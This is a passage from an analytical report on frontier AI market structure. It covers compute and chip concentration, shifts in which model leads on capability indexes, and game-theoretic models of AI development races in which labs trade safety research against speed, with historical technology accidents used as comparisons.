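| Apollo 1 | Present, but its effect is disputed | Published and overlooked | Weak inside NASA |
| Soyuz 1 | Strong | Known to officials, who overruled objections | None |
| Windscale | Strong | Past problems did not lead to a proper manual | None |
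| K-19 | Strong | Trials revealed poor work | Weak |
| Naval Reactors | Present | Went directly to the director | Outside reviews and a director with unusual independence |
| Chernobyl | Little from rivals | Shared, then neglected | Weak |
| 737 MAX | Strong | Partly hidden from pilots and the regulator | Present, but it relied on Boeing's staff |

The most consistent weakness in the six failures is the lack of an effective independent check. Haste made several of them more likely, but Chernobyl happened without a race, and Naval Reactors did well during one. Secrecy in the strict sense explains less than it first appears to, because before the Apollo 1, Soyuz 1 and Chernobyl accidents, people who could have acted already had the warning or could easily have found it.

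Selection bias affects these six failures too, because programmes with equally weak checks but no accident attract no inquiry. Nobody has measured accident rates for comparable technologies under rivalry and monopoly.

Even Naval Reactors' long record is weaker evidence than it seems. By 2011 the world's commercial nuclear plants had operated for about 14,500 reactor-years, and five reactors had suffered severe damage: one each at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and three at Fukushima. At that rate, a fleet would average about 2.4 such accidents in 7,000 reactor-years. If accidents were independent, it would still have about a 9 percent chance of having none. Naval reactors are also smaller than commercial ones and do a different job, so the two records are not directly comparable.

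Concentration can remove one reason to rush. Without Airbus, Boeing would have had more time to design a new aircraft. Concentration can also remove outside scrutiny, as it did at Windscale, where the organisation that needed the tritium decided whether the reactor was safe. A monopoly can preserve some scrutiny by giving a safety authority a secure position and the power to delay the work, but this works only if the monopoly's leaders accept those delays even when a rival is close behind.

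## How concentrated is frontier AI, and has competition sped it up?

The market for AI models looks competitive by Shapiro's test of contestability. Several developers offer models of similar quality, and a company that runs its software on one model can often switch to a competitor's within days. Airlines that distrusted the 737 MAX, by contrast, faced a wait of years for an Airbus. However, AI developers depend on a few companies for chips and data centres.

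### Concentration from chip machines to models

The supply chain begins with ASML, the only seller of EUV machines. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes most of the chips in American AI data centres. Nvidia designs most of them. Stanford estimates that Nvidia's chips provide over 60 percent of the world's AI computing power, while MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) puts the company's share of the market for AI processors at more than 80 percent. The estimates probably differ because Google designs its own processors, called TPUs, and keeps many for its own use, which adds to the world's computing power but not to market sales.

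Nvidia's position is less secure than ASML's. The computing power of the TPUs shipped by Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to *Data Insights*, a series from the research organisation Epoch AI. It reached the equivalent of 2 million H100s, the Nvidia processor analysts use as a unit of compute. Stanford's worldwide count was 17.1 million. Nvidia also has powerful customers. Four or five of them provided about half of its data-centre revenue, according to Epoch AI. A new chip designer would still need scarce components from other companies. Memory and advanced packaging, which joins the parts of a processor together, were the bottlenecks in 2025, according to another of the *Data Insights*.

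Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. According to figures reposted by longform.social, Microsoft had just under 3.5 million H100-equivalents, Amazon 2.5 million, Meta 2.25 million and Oracle about 1 million, while Google had far more than any of them. If Google had between 4 and 6 million and no company outside the five had more than 5 percent of the total, the HHI for owners would be between 0.12 and 0.15, below the American threshold for a highly concentrated market.

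Concentration is much higher between countries. MUFG puts the United States at about 75 percent of frontier AI compute and China at 15 percent.

| Layer | Shares measured | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | Sales | ASML, 100% | 1 |
| Countries | Frontier AI compute | United States, about 75% | About 0.59 |
| AI chip designers | Installed compute | Nvidia, over 60% | At least 0.36 |
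| Data-centre owners | Installed compute | Google, perhaps a quarter | 0.12 to 0.15 |

The companies that develop the best AI models often don't own the data centres they use. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, own very little of their hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. They rent it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. Some of the companies that rent out hardware also invest in the developers and compete with them. Google owns part of Anthropic, rents it computers and sells a rival model, Gemini, so it could gain from giving Anthropic worse terms, much as SpaceX could gain from delaying Starlink's competitors.

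Revenue is concentrated too, but the leader's share has been falling. At the end of 2024, OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $6 billion and Anthropic's was about $1 billion. A year later, OpenAI's was more than $20 billion and Anthropic's was about $9 billion, so OpenAI's share of their combined revenue had fallen from about 86 percent to about 69 percent. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold, and he expected Anthropic to overtake OpenAI. His figures exclude Gemini, whose revenue is hard to separate from the rest of Google's.

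### Customers and competition authorities

Defence ministries buy frontier AI, but they are small customers. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Receiving the full amount in one year would add only about 1 percent to OpenAI's revenue. The Pentagon therefore has far less influence over the pace of AI than it had over integrated circuits in 1962, when it bought every one produced. It can still favour one supplier. In early 2026 it moved to exclude Anthropic, which had refused to drop its limits on the use of its AI for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and OpenAI agreed to supply classified networks.

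Competition authorities have looked mainly at the ties between developers and cloud companies. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Its staff reported in January 2025 that such deals could limit other developers' access to compute and engineers, and make it expensive for developers to switch cloud providers. The study did not lead directly to any penalty. The FTC has also been investigating Microsoft more broadly, including its cloud and AI businesses, and was questioning its competitors in early 2026. Britain's competition authority reviewed the same three partnerships and concluded that its merger rules did not cover them.

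An American judge found that Google had illegally monopolised internet search, and in September 2025 he barred it from making exclusive distribution deals for search or its Gemini app. He did not make Google sell its browser, partly because AI chatbots had begun to threaten its search business. None of these proceedings has split a frontier developer or merged two, so they don't provide the kind of evidence the Bell cases did.

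### How often does the lead change?

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines more than 50 tests of AI models into a single score. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, had the highest score for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Epoch AI counts 17 top-scoring models from then until June 2026, which led for a median of about seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* interprets the shorter leads as a sign that competition has become much fiercer.

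Many of those changes, however, were one OpenAI model replacing another. In Epoch AI's table of record-setting models, the leading model changed 17 times up to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, but the lead passed from one company to another only nine times. The next table counts the days each company led between the releases of Claude 3 Opus and Claude Fable 5.

| Company | Days in the lead | Share of the period |
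|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 668 | 80% |
| Anthropic | 124 | 15% |
| Google | 39 | 5% |

Globaia, a site that uses Epoch's data, later counted 12 changes of lead between companies since GPT-4. Some were by margins too small to mean much. For example, Claude Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 Pro by less than one point, although each model's score had a margin of error of about three points either way.

A short stay at the top doesn't necessarily indicate rivalry. The frontier has recently advanced by about 14 points a year, or 1.9 points every seven weeks. A monopolist that released a 1.9-point improvement every seven weeks would produce the same median stay. OpenAI did something similar between December 2025 and April 2026, when it set four consecutive records.

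The gap between the leader and its rivals is better evidence of contestability. By mid-August 2026, eight companies had released a model within 7.4 points of the record, or about six months of progress at the recent rate. Five were American (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) and three were Chinese (Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot). If one of them stopped improving its models, its customers would soon have several better alternatives.

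Customers can also use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026, the best open models were on average four months behind the best models overall, compared with three months in an earlier study. It counts an open model as having caught up unless the older leader was significantly better. If it required a higher score instead, the lag would be six months. The true gap may be larger still, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and leading companies do not always release their best models.

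Chinese developers are closer to the leaders than their share of compute suggests. The Next Web (2026) reports that in March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by 39 points on Arena, which ranks models by having people choose between pairs of answers. Under the usual formula for such rankings, people would prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. Epoch's index shows a clearer gap. No Chinese model has held the record, and an American model first passed the score of Moonshot's Kimi K3 four and a half months before Kimi K3 was released in July 2026.

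### What changed when progress accelerated?

According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. METR, an AI evaluation organisation, estimates the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Epoch AI reports that progress on this measure also sped up, by 40 percent, starting in October 2024.

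Competition is a possible explanation, since Claude 3 Opus had ended GPT-4's long lead only weeks before April 2024. OpenAI's progress is consistent with this. Its November 2023 version of GPT-4 scored no higher than the original, and with no close rival at the time, OpenAI might well have concentrated on making the model cheaper. Its April 2024 version, released six weeks after Claude 3 Opus, set a new record. However, the differences in score are smaller than the margins of error, and the April model must have been in development before Claude 3 Opus was released.

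The exact date is also doubtful. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains that the method assumes a single moment of acceleration, while a real acceleration might be gradual. The size of the change depends partly on the scale, because equal numbers of points may not represent equal gains in ability. A forum post, *General capability*, compares the index to IQ for this reason. Developers can also train their models to do well on the tests, as Epoch AI acknowledges.

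A change in training methods explains more of the pattern. In September 2024 OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of progress and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. On those three, separate trends for reasoning models and earlier models fit the data best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. The result held when Epoch adjusted for more frequent releases, which can make progress look faster.

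At about the same time, developers let models use more compute while answering questions and relied more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Such training works best where a computer can check the answer, as it often can in mathematics and programming, which make up most of the three measures that accelerated. The fourth measure, which allows a model only five attempts at unusual programming tasks and no outside tools, did not accelerate. If rivalry alone had made researchers work harder, progress should have accelerated more widely. But customers pay well for help with programming, so competition may have encouraged developers to focus on it.

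OpenAI published research on training models to reason step by step in May 2023, during GPT-4's long lead, so at least some of the work behind the acceleration began when OpenAI had no close competitor in model quality. Rivals then helped spread the method. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and published an account of how it trained R1.

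Epoch reports that the largest cloud companies' capital spending quadrupled after GPT-4's release, and Stanford estimates that the world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Competition probably encouraged some of this spending, since each company feared falling behind. But a monopolist might also have invested heavily after seeing how many people wanted ChatGPT.

AI systems now help with AI research, but that cannot easily explain the acceleration in 2024. In a forum comment, Popst argued that the acceleration came at least 18 months before AI coding tools began to speed up researchers. He also suggested that it might be temporary, because developers had started from a low level of spending on the new methods. Even the more recent benefit from AI assistance is uncertain. In a risk report, Anthropic relied on a survey of how its staff used AI. METR (2026) reviewed the report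 and concluded that the survey was weak evidence because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

### How companies responded to rivals

Individual episodes provide more direct evidence of competition's effects. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within weeks *The New York Times* reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red". Google had announced a conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021 but had given the public only limited access. It announced a chatbot based on LaMDA in February 2023 and opened it to users in March. Competition sped up the release of technology Google had already invented, much as the 1956 decree sped up the use of Bell's patents.

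Google also reduced internal competition in April 2023 by merging its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, which it said would speed up progress. The combined laboratory first led Epoch's index almost two years later, with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but there is no way to know whether two separate laboratories would have taken longer.

DeepSeek's R1 provoked a faster response. A week after its release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "invigorating" to have a new competitor and promised to "pull up some releases". OpenAI had announced in December that a new reasoning model, o3-mini, would arrive around the end of January, so its release four days after Altman's comments is not evidence that DeepSeek hurried it. A clearer change came in August 2025, when OpenAI released its first open-weight language models since 2019. Altman had said soon after R1 appeared that the company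 needed a different strategy on open models.

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025 and took the lead on Epoch's index. Two weeks later, OpenAI's Sam Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff and postponed work on advertising and other products to improve ChatGPT's speed, reliability and personalisation. OpenAI regained the lead when it released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro. Press reports said OpenAI had brought the release forward, but a senior executive said the model had been in development for many months and that the code red was not the reason for its timing.

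These episodes are good evidence that developers watch each other closely and change their priorities, but weaker evidence that research gets faster. If a company releases a finished model two weeks early, the public frontier is about half a point higher for two weeks and then returns to the same path. The overall rate of progress rises only if rivalry also leads the company to spend more, choose better projects or learn from other developers' work.

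### Chinese efficiency under export controls

The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. It aimed to slow a rival state, but a shortage of chips also gave Chinese developers a reason to use them more efficiently.

DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s. Nvidia had designed this chip for China to comply with the first set of rules, with slower connections between processors. DeepSeek's engineers wrote software to hide the delays and did much of the arithmetic at lower precision, which takes less time and memory. They also divided the model into many specialised parts. Only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, are active at a time. A common approximation is that training takes six operations for each active parameter and each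 token, which is a word or part of a word. With 14.8 trillion tokens, that gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

This matches Epoch's estimate. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, released five months before DeepSeek-V3, used about 11 times as much compute and scores lower on Epoch's index. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million, assuming it rented the chips for $2 an hour each. That figure excludes spending on staff and earlier experiments.

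It is harder to show that the controls caused this efficiency. DeepSeek could use research published in the 21 months between the releases of GPT-4 and DeepSeek V3, and efficient training saves money for any company. OpenAI, which did not face export controls, released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. It used about 1.6 times as much training compute as Moonshot's Kimi K2, released the month before, and achieved almost the same score. That compute gap is far smaller than the one between DeepSeek V3 and Llama, which suggests that much of the efficiency came from methods available to both American and Chinese companies.

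The controls have also limited what Chinese companies can do with their methods. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. That figure could fall to about 1 percent by 2028 without foreign memory. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that access to advanced chips was a bigger problem for his company than money. Smuggling makes the controls' effect harder to estimate. Trade data are consistent with more than $3 billion of chips having reached China illegally through Malaysia. The controls may therefore have directed Chinese research towards efficiency while slowing it overall.

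### Would pooled compute be faster?

The first argument for concentration is that it would reduce duplicated work. Several companies build similar models, run many of the same failed experiments and keep the results secret. If three laboratories combined, they could run each experiment once and use the savings for larger ones.

Suppose research speed rises with the square root of compute, so that four times the compute makes research twice as fast. If three equal laboratories merged, they would have three times the compute of one and would advance about 1.73 times as fast as one working alone. Weaker incentives and less variety of approach would cancel this gain if they reduced the merged laboratory's speed by 42 percent.

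The comparison with one laboratory working alone overstates the benefit of merging, because rivals learn from one another by reading published research, hiring each other's staff and studying each other's products. Suppose each laboratory can use a fraction s of the progress made by each of its two rivals, counting only progress it would not have made itself. Each then advances at a speed of 1 + 2s. If s is 0.37, the three separate laboratories advance as fast as the merged one. The table repeats the calculation for other relationships between compute and speed.

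| Speed rises with compute to the power of | Speed of the merged laboratory | Value of s at which separate laboratories are as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.39 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 1.73 | 0.37 |
| 0.7 | 2.16 | 0.58 |

Nobody knows the right power or value of s. The short lag of open models suggests that a lot of knowledge spreads, but it could also mean that laboratories make the same discoveries independently, which would make s low. If weaker incentives slowed the merged laboratory by a fifth, the value of s needed in the middle row would fall from 0.37 to 0.19.

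Developers differ in size. If the top five used half of the world's compute and OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent, a merger of the five would have 3.3 to 5 times as much compute as OpenAI alone. Under the square-root assumption, its research would be 1.8 to 2.2 times as fast as OpenAI's. This estimate is probably too high, because much of that compute is used to answer customers' questions, and the merged company would still need it for that.

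Pooling looks best when everyone agrees on the next step and the main obstacle is the cost of one very large training run. It looks worse when nobody knows which method will work, as Nelson argued about weapons, and this was the case with reasoning models. A merged laboratory could have funded work on them alongside larger conventional models, but its managers could not have learned from a competitor's results that they were neglecting it.

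### Why nobody has isolated the effect of competition

No existing study measures how market structure changes the pace of AI progress. In *Beyond Monoliths*, Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) argue that control of large models by a few companies limits innovation, because smaller developers cannot afford the compute and users prefer a single product that does everything. They propose sending each question to whichever of many specialised models suits it best. They do not measure how much concentration has slowed progress, and most of them worked for Martian, a company that sells such technology.

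A convincing study of whether competition sped up frontier AI would need a change in competition that AI progress did not cause. Faster progress attracts investors and new companies, so competition and progress can rise together even if competition does not cause progress. Watzinger and Schnitzer could compare Bell's technologies with similar ones, but frontier AI has no obvious comparison group because the same companies and methods affect almost every kind of AI model.

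There are also too few observations, since the relevant history covers less than four years and about eight companies. Their models all benefited from the same growth in chips, and developers rarely publish how much compute they devote to research, so an outsider cannot easily tell whether a rival made a company work harder or the company had more hardware. A merger between two leading developers, or the sudden exit of one, would provide better evidence if researchers could track other developers' compute and research before and after.

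## What do models of AI races predict about safety?

Researchers have had no merger or sudden exit among the leading developers to study, so they have used models to examine how competition affects safety. The patent-race models described earlier predict faster invention with more rivals, but they leave out the harm if the invention goes wrong. Models of AI races add a disaster that can hurt every competitor. Most predict that rivalry makes the disaster more likely, though they differ on how many rivals make it most likely and whether rivals can restrain one another.

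### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) introduced the model that most later papers extend or dispute. In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI works with probability 0.7 and causes a disaster with probability 0.3.

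A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. Enmity is 0 if the teams do not care who wins and 1 if they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

A single team would choose complete safety because cutting corners would gain it nothing, but a team with a close rival risks being overtaken if it does the same. Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. The second team can draw level by lowering its own safety to s − Δ, which would also be its chance of building a successful AI. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e), where e is its enmity toward the leader. The two payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e, and any higher level of safety would tempt the second team to overtake. With enmity of 1, a leader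 that is ahead by 0.3 can therefore choose safety of at most 0.3, which means at least a 70 percent risk of disaster.

The table applies the model's formulas to teams with enmity of 1. The value of μ sets how much skill matters. When μ is low, a weak team can make up for most of its disadvantage by skimping on safety.

| What each team knows | Two teams, μ = 2 | Five teams, μ = 2 | Two teams, μ = 8 | Five teams, μ = 8 |
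|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 12% | 27% |

Extra teams usually raise the risk, except when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

Information also raises the risk. Teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, because nobody can discover that a rival is close. Armstrong and colleagues considered this their most surprising result, and it depends on their assumption that the team with even the smallest lead is certain to win.

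In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) instead assume that a small lead raises a team's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. They found that publishing every team's capability is more dangerous than keeping it private only if small leads are close to decisive. Otherwise, publication tends to reduce the danger, because teams that learn they are far apart compete less.

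In another version of the model, the losing team's AI can also cause harm. This makes the race more dangerous, partly because losers are more likely to have cut corners and partly because each team relies on the other's precautions. This version is closer to today's AI market, where eight companies have released models near the frontier and customers use all of them.

### Does the number of rivals matter?

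In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each new team brings its own capability. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead fixes the industry's total resources and examines the effect of dividing them among more firms. The firms are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match or outperform people at a wide range of mental tasks, and each firm divides its resources between speed and safety.

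When more firms share the pool, they spend a larger part of it on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. A merger slows research in this model because a firm with fewer rivals chooses to spend more on safety. In the earlier example of pooled compute, a merger could speed up research because the merged laboratory spent everything on capability.

The model also has a critical market size, a number of firms below which a firm can expect to benefit from reaching AGI. Above it, the risk is so high that even the winner should expect a loss, but the firms keep racing.

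For example, suppose safe AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it and nothing to its rivals, while a catastrophe costs every firm 150. If the risk of catastrophe is 30 percent, winning is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 150 = 25. If competition pushes the risk to 50 percent, winning is worth 50 − 75 = −25. But a firm that drops out and lets a rival win at the same risk can expect −75, so it is still better off winning. Dziuda explains that firms in this position "may as well participate" (UChicago Harris, 2026). The researchers think this could be why some AI executives warn about the technology and ask for regulation while investing billions in it.

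Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical market size. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms spend some of them on safety. With many firms, extra resources make AGI more dangerous, probably because a firm in a crowded race gains little by protecting an outcome it already expects to be bad, and so uses them mainly to avoid losing. A limit on compute could therefore reduce the danger in a crowded industry and increase it in a concentrated one.

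*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the three, reaches a different conclusion about the number of rivals. In its model, each player decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make a stronger product, and the risk of catastrophe depends only on the least restricted product. A player that is stricter than its loosest rival weakens its own product without making anybody safer, so all the players end up with the same restrictions. The player that most wants to win determines how strict those restrictions can be.

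Polborn finds that the second competitor creates the danger and that further competitors reduce it, because one player's small gain in strength is less likely to decide a contest among many. In the model, the temptation to loosen restrictions is proportional to

(N − 1)v / (N(N + v))

where N is the number of players and v is the value of winning, measured against the loss from a catastrophe. If v is 0.5, this expression is 0.100 for two players, 0.095 for three and 0.073 for five, so two rivals are the worst case. If v is 3, the values are 0.30, 0.33 and 0.30, and three rivals are the worst case. Polborn's claim about two rivals therefore holds only if winning matters no more than avoiding the catastrophe. The formula gives zero for a single player whatever v is, so it supports the claim that the first rival does the most harm better than it supports any ranking of two, three and five.

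### The price of one more month

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) works out how much safety a laboratory would want in return for slowing down during a "takeoff period". This period begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Danger rises with capability during this period, but safety research continues. A laboratory that moves slowly therefore knows more about safety when it reaches each dangerous level of capability, but it also spends more months exposed to the models it already has.

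Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, which adds up the monthly rates of catastrophe. If the rate stays at 1 percent a month, the total after twelve months is 0.12, which corresponds to a probability of catastrophe of about 11 percent. The hurdle is the reduction in cumulative hazard that a laboratory demands before it will accept one more month of delay:

hurdle = Nr + k(N − 1)P / (P + NB)

N is the number of laboratories, and r is the monthly discount rate, the rate at which future profits lose value for each month of delay. P is the prize for commercial leadership, which only one laboratory can win. B is the value each laboratory keeps if there is no catastrophe, whether or not it wins the prize. The parameter k measures how much arriving earlier improves a laboratory's odds of winning. Gan uses r = 0.0025, k = 0.075 and P = 3B. At that value of k, a one-year head start multiplies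 a laboratory's odds against a rival by about 2.5.

With three laboratories, arriving a month earlier is worth 2.75 percent of a laboratory's expected value. Earlier profits account for 0.25 points of this and better odds of winning for 2.5. But each laboratory bears only a third of the hazard that its speed adds, so a month's delay is worthwhile to it only if the hazard falls by three times 2.75, or 8.25 percent. The table divides this hurdle into its parts, in percent a month. The last two columns give the length of the takeoff period and the probability of catastrophe during it.

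| Laboratories | Waiting for profits | Hazard that others bear | Contest for the prize | Hurdle | Months | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 69 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 28 | 53% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 8.3 | 18 | 75% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 9.6 | 10.6 | 15 | 81% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 11.3 | 12.5 | 15 | 81% |

The row for one laboratory also describes several laboratories bound by a common rule, because they all arrive together and none falls behind by waiting. Three racing laboratories take 18 months to get through the takeoff period, compared with 69 months under the common rule.

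The common rule cuts the share of compute that goes to capability research from 50 percent to 0.06 percent. Research still finishes within six years because compute in the model doubles every six months. Gan also calculates a milder rule that allows at most 12 months of delay. Under that rule, the takeoff lasts 30 months and the probability of catastrophe is 47 percent.

These numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose k so that three racing laboratories would spend half their compute on capability research. The model therefore calculates the effect of a common rule if the race were already that fast and dangerous. When Gan lowers the racing laboratories' probability of catastrophe to 25 percent and refits the model, the hurdle for three laboratories drops from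 8.3 to 1.7 percent a month. A common rule then reduces the probability to 3.8 percent, so it prevents much less harm than in the main scenario. If racing carries less than about an 11.8 percent probability of catastrophe, no value of k makes the laboratories race as fast as Gan assumes. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher gives a probability of 5 to 10 percent, though those surveys did not ask about a takeoff at full speed.

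Two other assumptions affect the comparison between rows. In Gan's model, each laboratory keeps its own compute when another joins, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool. Gan divides a fixed amount of hazard among the laboratories, so a new one adds no danger unless it changes how fast the others go. If each new laboratory brought its own hazard, the contest's part of the hurdle would be greatest with three laboratories and then fall, following the same formula as Polborn's temptation with v equal to 3. The total risk would still rise up to five laboratories, the most Gan tried, because a catastrophe could start in more places.

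Gan also fixes the share of compute that goes to safety research, at 5 percent. When that share is raised to 25 percent for every laboratory, they put 75 percent into capability research instead of 50. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 percent, a smaller drop than if they had kept to the same pace. Rivals' responses also limit what one laboratory can achieve by slowing down alone. If one of the three adopts the common rule's pace, the others cut their share for capability research only from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also expect rivals to slow down when one firm credibly commits to caution, but judging by Gan's results, they might slow only slightly.

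Gan's most unexpected result is that full openness makes laboratories move at the pace of the common rule, even without a regulator. If every laboratory publishes each capability finding immediately, all of them work from the same level of technology. None can get ahead, and research by any of them brings the same danger to all. Each laboratory then has a hurdle of 0.25 percent.

Real openness would fall short of this, because a laboratory that publishes late keeps a head start. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trail the best models overall by about four months. With Gan's value of k, a publication delay of four months would raise a laboratory's odds against a rival by 35 percent. Laboratories could also keep some research private, and foreign rivals could use whatever they published. Gan defines catastrophe as a loss of control over AI, so the result leaves out harm from people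 who misuse published methods. The result is a reason to doubt that secrecy makes a race safer, but it does not show that releasing today's models would slow anyone down.

### Can two rivals restrain themselves?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a larger risk need not make rivals more careful, even if a catastrophe would ruin everyone. In its model, a catastrophe harms a developer equally no matter who causes it, so the harm cancels out when the developer compares moving first with letting someone else move first. The size of the catastrophe therefore has no effect on the race.

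That argument depends on a developer being unable to influence what its rival does next. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a constant rate slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger unless the more advanced firm is above the threshold, in which case a disaster could end both firms' profits for good at any moment.

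Suppose both firms' profits grow by 10 percent a year if they race, and the threshold rises at half their top speed. If they instead slow down to stay at the threshold, their profits grow by 5 percent a year with no risk. If racing carries a constant hazard, both firms do better by slowing down when that hazard exceeds about 5 percent a year.

Firms that want a slower race may still not get one, because a firm that sprints alone also takes profit from its rival. Fudenberg and Koh find three ranges of risk. When the hazard is low, the firms race. In a middle range, racing and pacing are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. When the hazard is high, only pacing is stable. A firm that falls behind races to catch up, so the leader knows its advantage will be temporary. The leader moves some distance past the threshold and then waits for safety or its rival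 to catch up, and neither firm needs a regulator to make it stop.

Faster progress in safety and more patient firms make pacing easier to sustain. Hidden capabilities make it harder, because a firm that can develop a model in secret for months can build a larger lead before its rival responds. This is a serious obstacle, since developers do keep their best models private for a time.

*Racing to Ruin*, a companion paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), assumes that a firm that stops can never restart. A firm decides whether to continue by comparing the resulting growth in profit with the risk of disaster. If continuing would raise its profits at a rate of 8 percent a year and the risk of disaster is 5 percent, it continues. Even a monopolist accepts some danger under this rule, unlike the single team in Armstrong and colleagues' model, which gains nothing from risk. Two competitors take the technology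 at least as far as a monopolist would, provided that a rival's progress does not make a firm's own progress less valuable.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, there is also a limit to how far they go, because each knows that if it stops, the other will be persuaded to stop too. If the news travels too slowly, the firms may never stop, and disaster becomes certain. Somewhat faster news can still do harm when firms are unsure whether their rival is rational, because each may keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped.

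Fudenberg and Koh's model and Armstrong and colleagues' model concern different information, so their conclusions about transparency conflict less than they seem to. Armstrong and colleagues' teams learn who is ahead and then make one final choice, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn what their rival is doing and can respond. Fudenberg and Koh's setup better describes companies that release several models a year. But their main model has only two firms, and neither can make the safety threshold rise faster by spending more on research. Their results are encouraging about self-restraint between two well-informed leaders but are much weaker evidence about eight companies in two countries.

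### When unsafe models cost their users money

The race models leave out an ordinary reason for firms to invest in safety, which is that mistakes are expensive. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) considers one provider of a language model and several competing firms that build products with it, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. If a chatbot gives someone bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Both the agencies and the provider can pay for extra training that makes such errors rarer.

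Tsoy finds that competing agencies generally invest more in safety than would maximise their combined profit. The reason is that part of what an agency gains from safety is business taken from its rival, as a calculation with the model's profit formula shows. Suppose two agencies serve a market of a million customers, with fairly similar products (0.5 on a scale where 1 means identical) and a cost of 0.4 per sale, part of which comes from chatbot errors. If one agency trains its chatbot better and cuts its cost to 0.3, its profit rises by about 28,400, ignoring the provider's fee. Its rival loses about 6,200 because some of its customers leave, so the two together gain 22,200. Training that costs 25,000 would therefore raise the first agency's profit but reduce the pair's combined profit.

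Laboratories in Gan's model also race to take business from rivals, but they do so by arriving early, so the two models do not contradict each other. The agencies' errors are frequent, mostly harm the firm that makes them and become easier to prevent with more data. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks from the analysis. A company could be very careful about its chatbot's legal advice and still hurry its next model, because both would win it customers.

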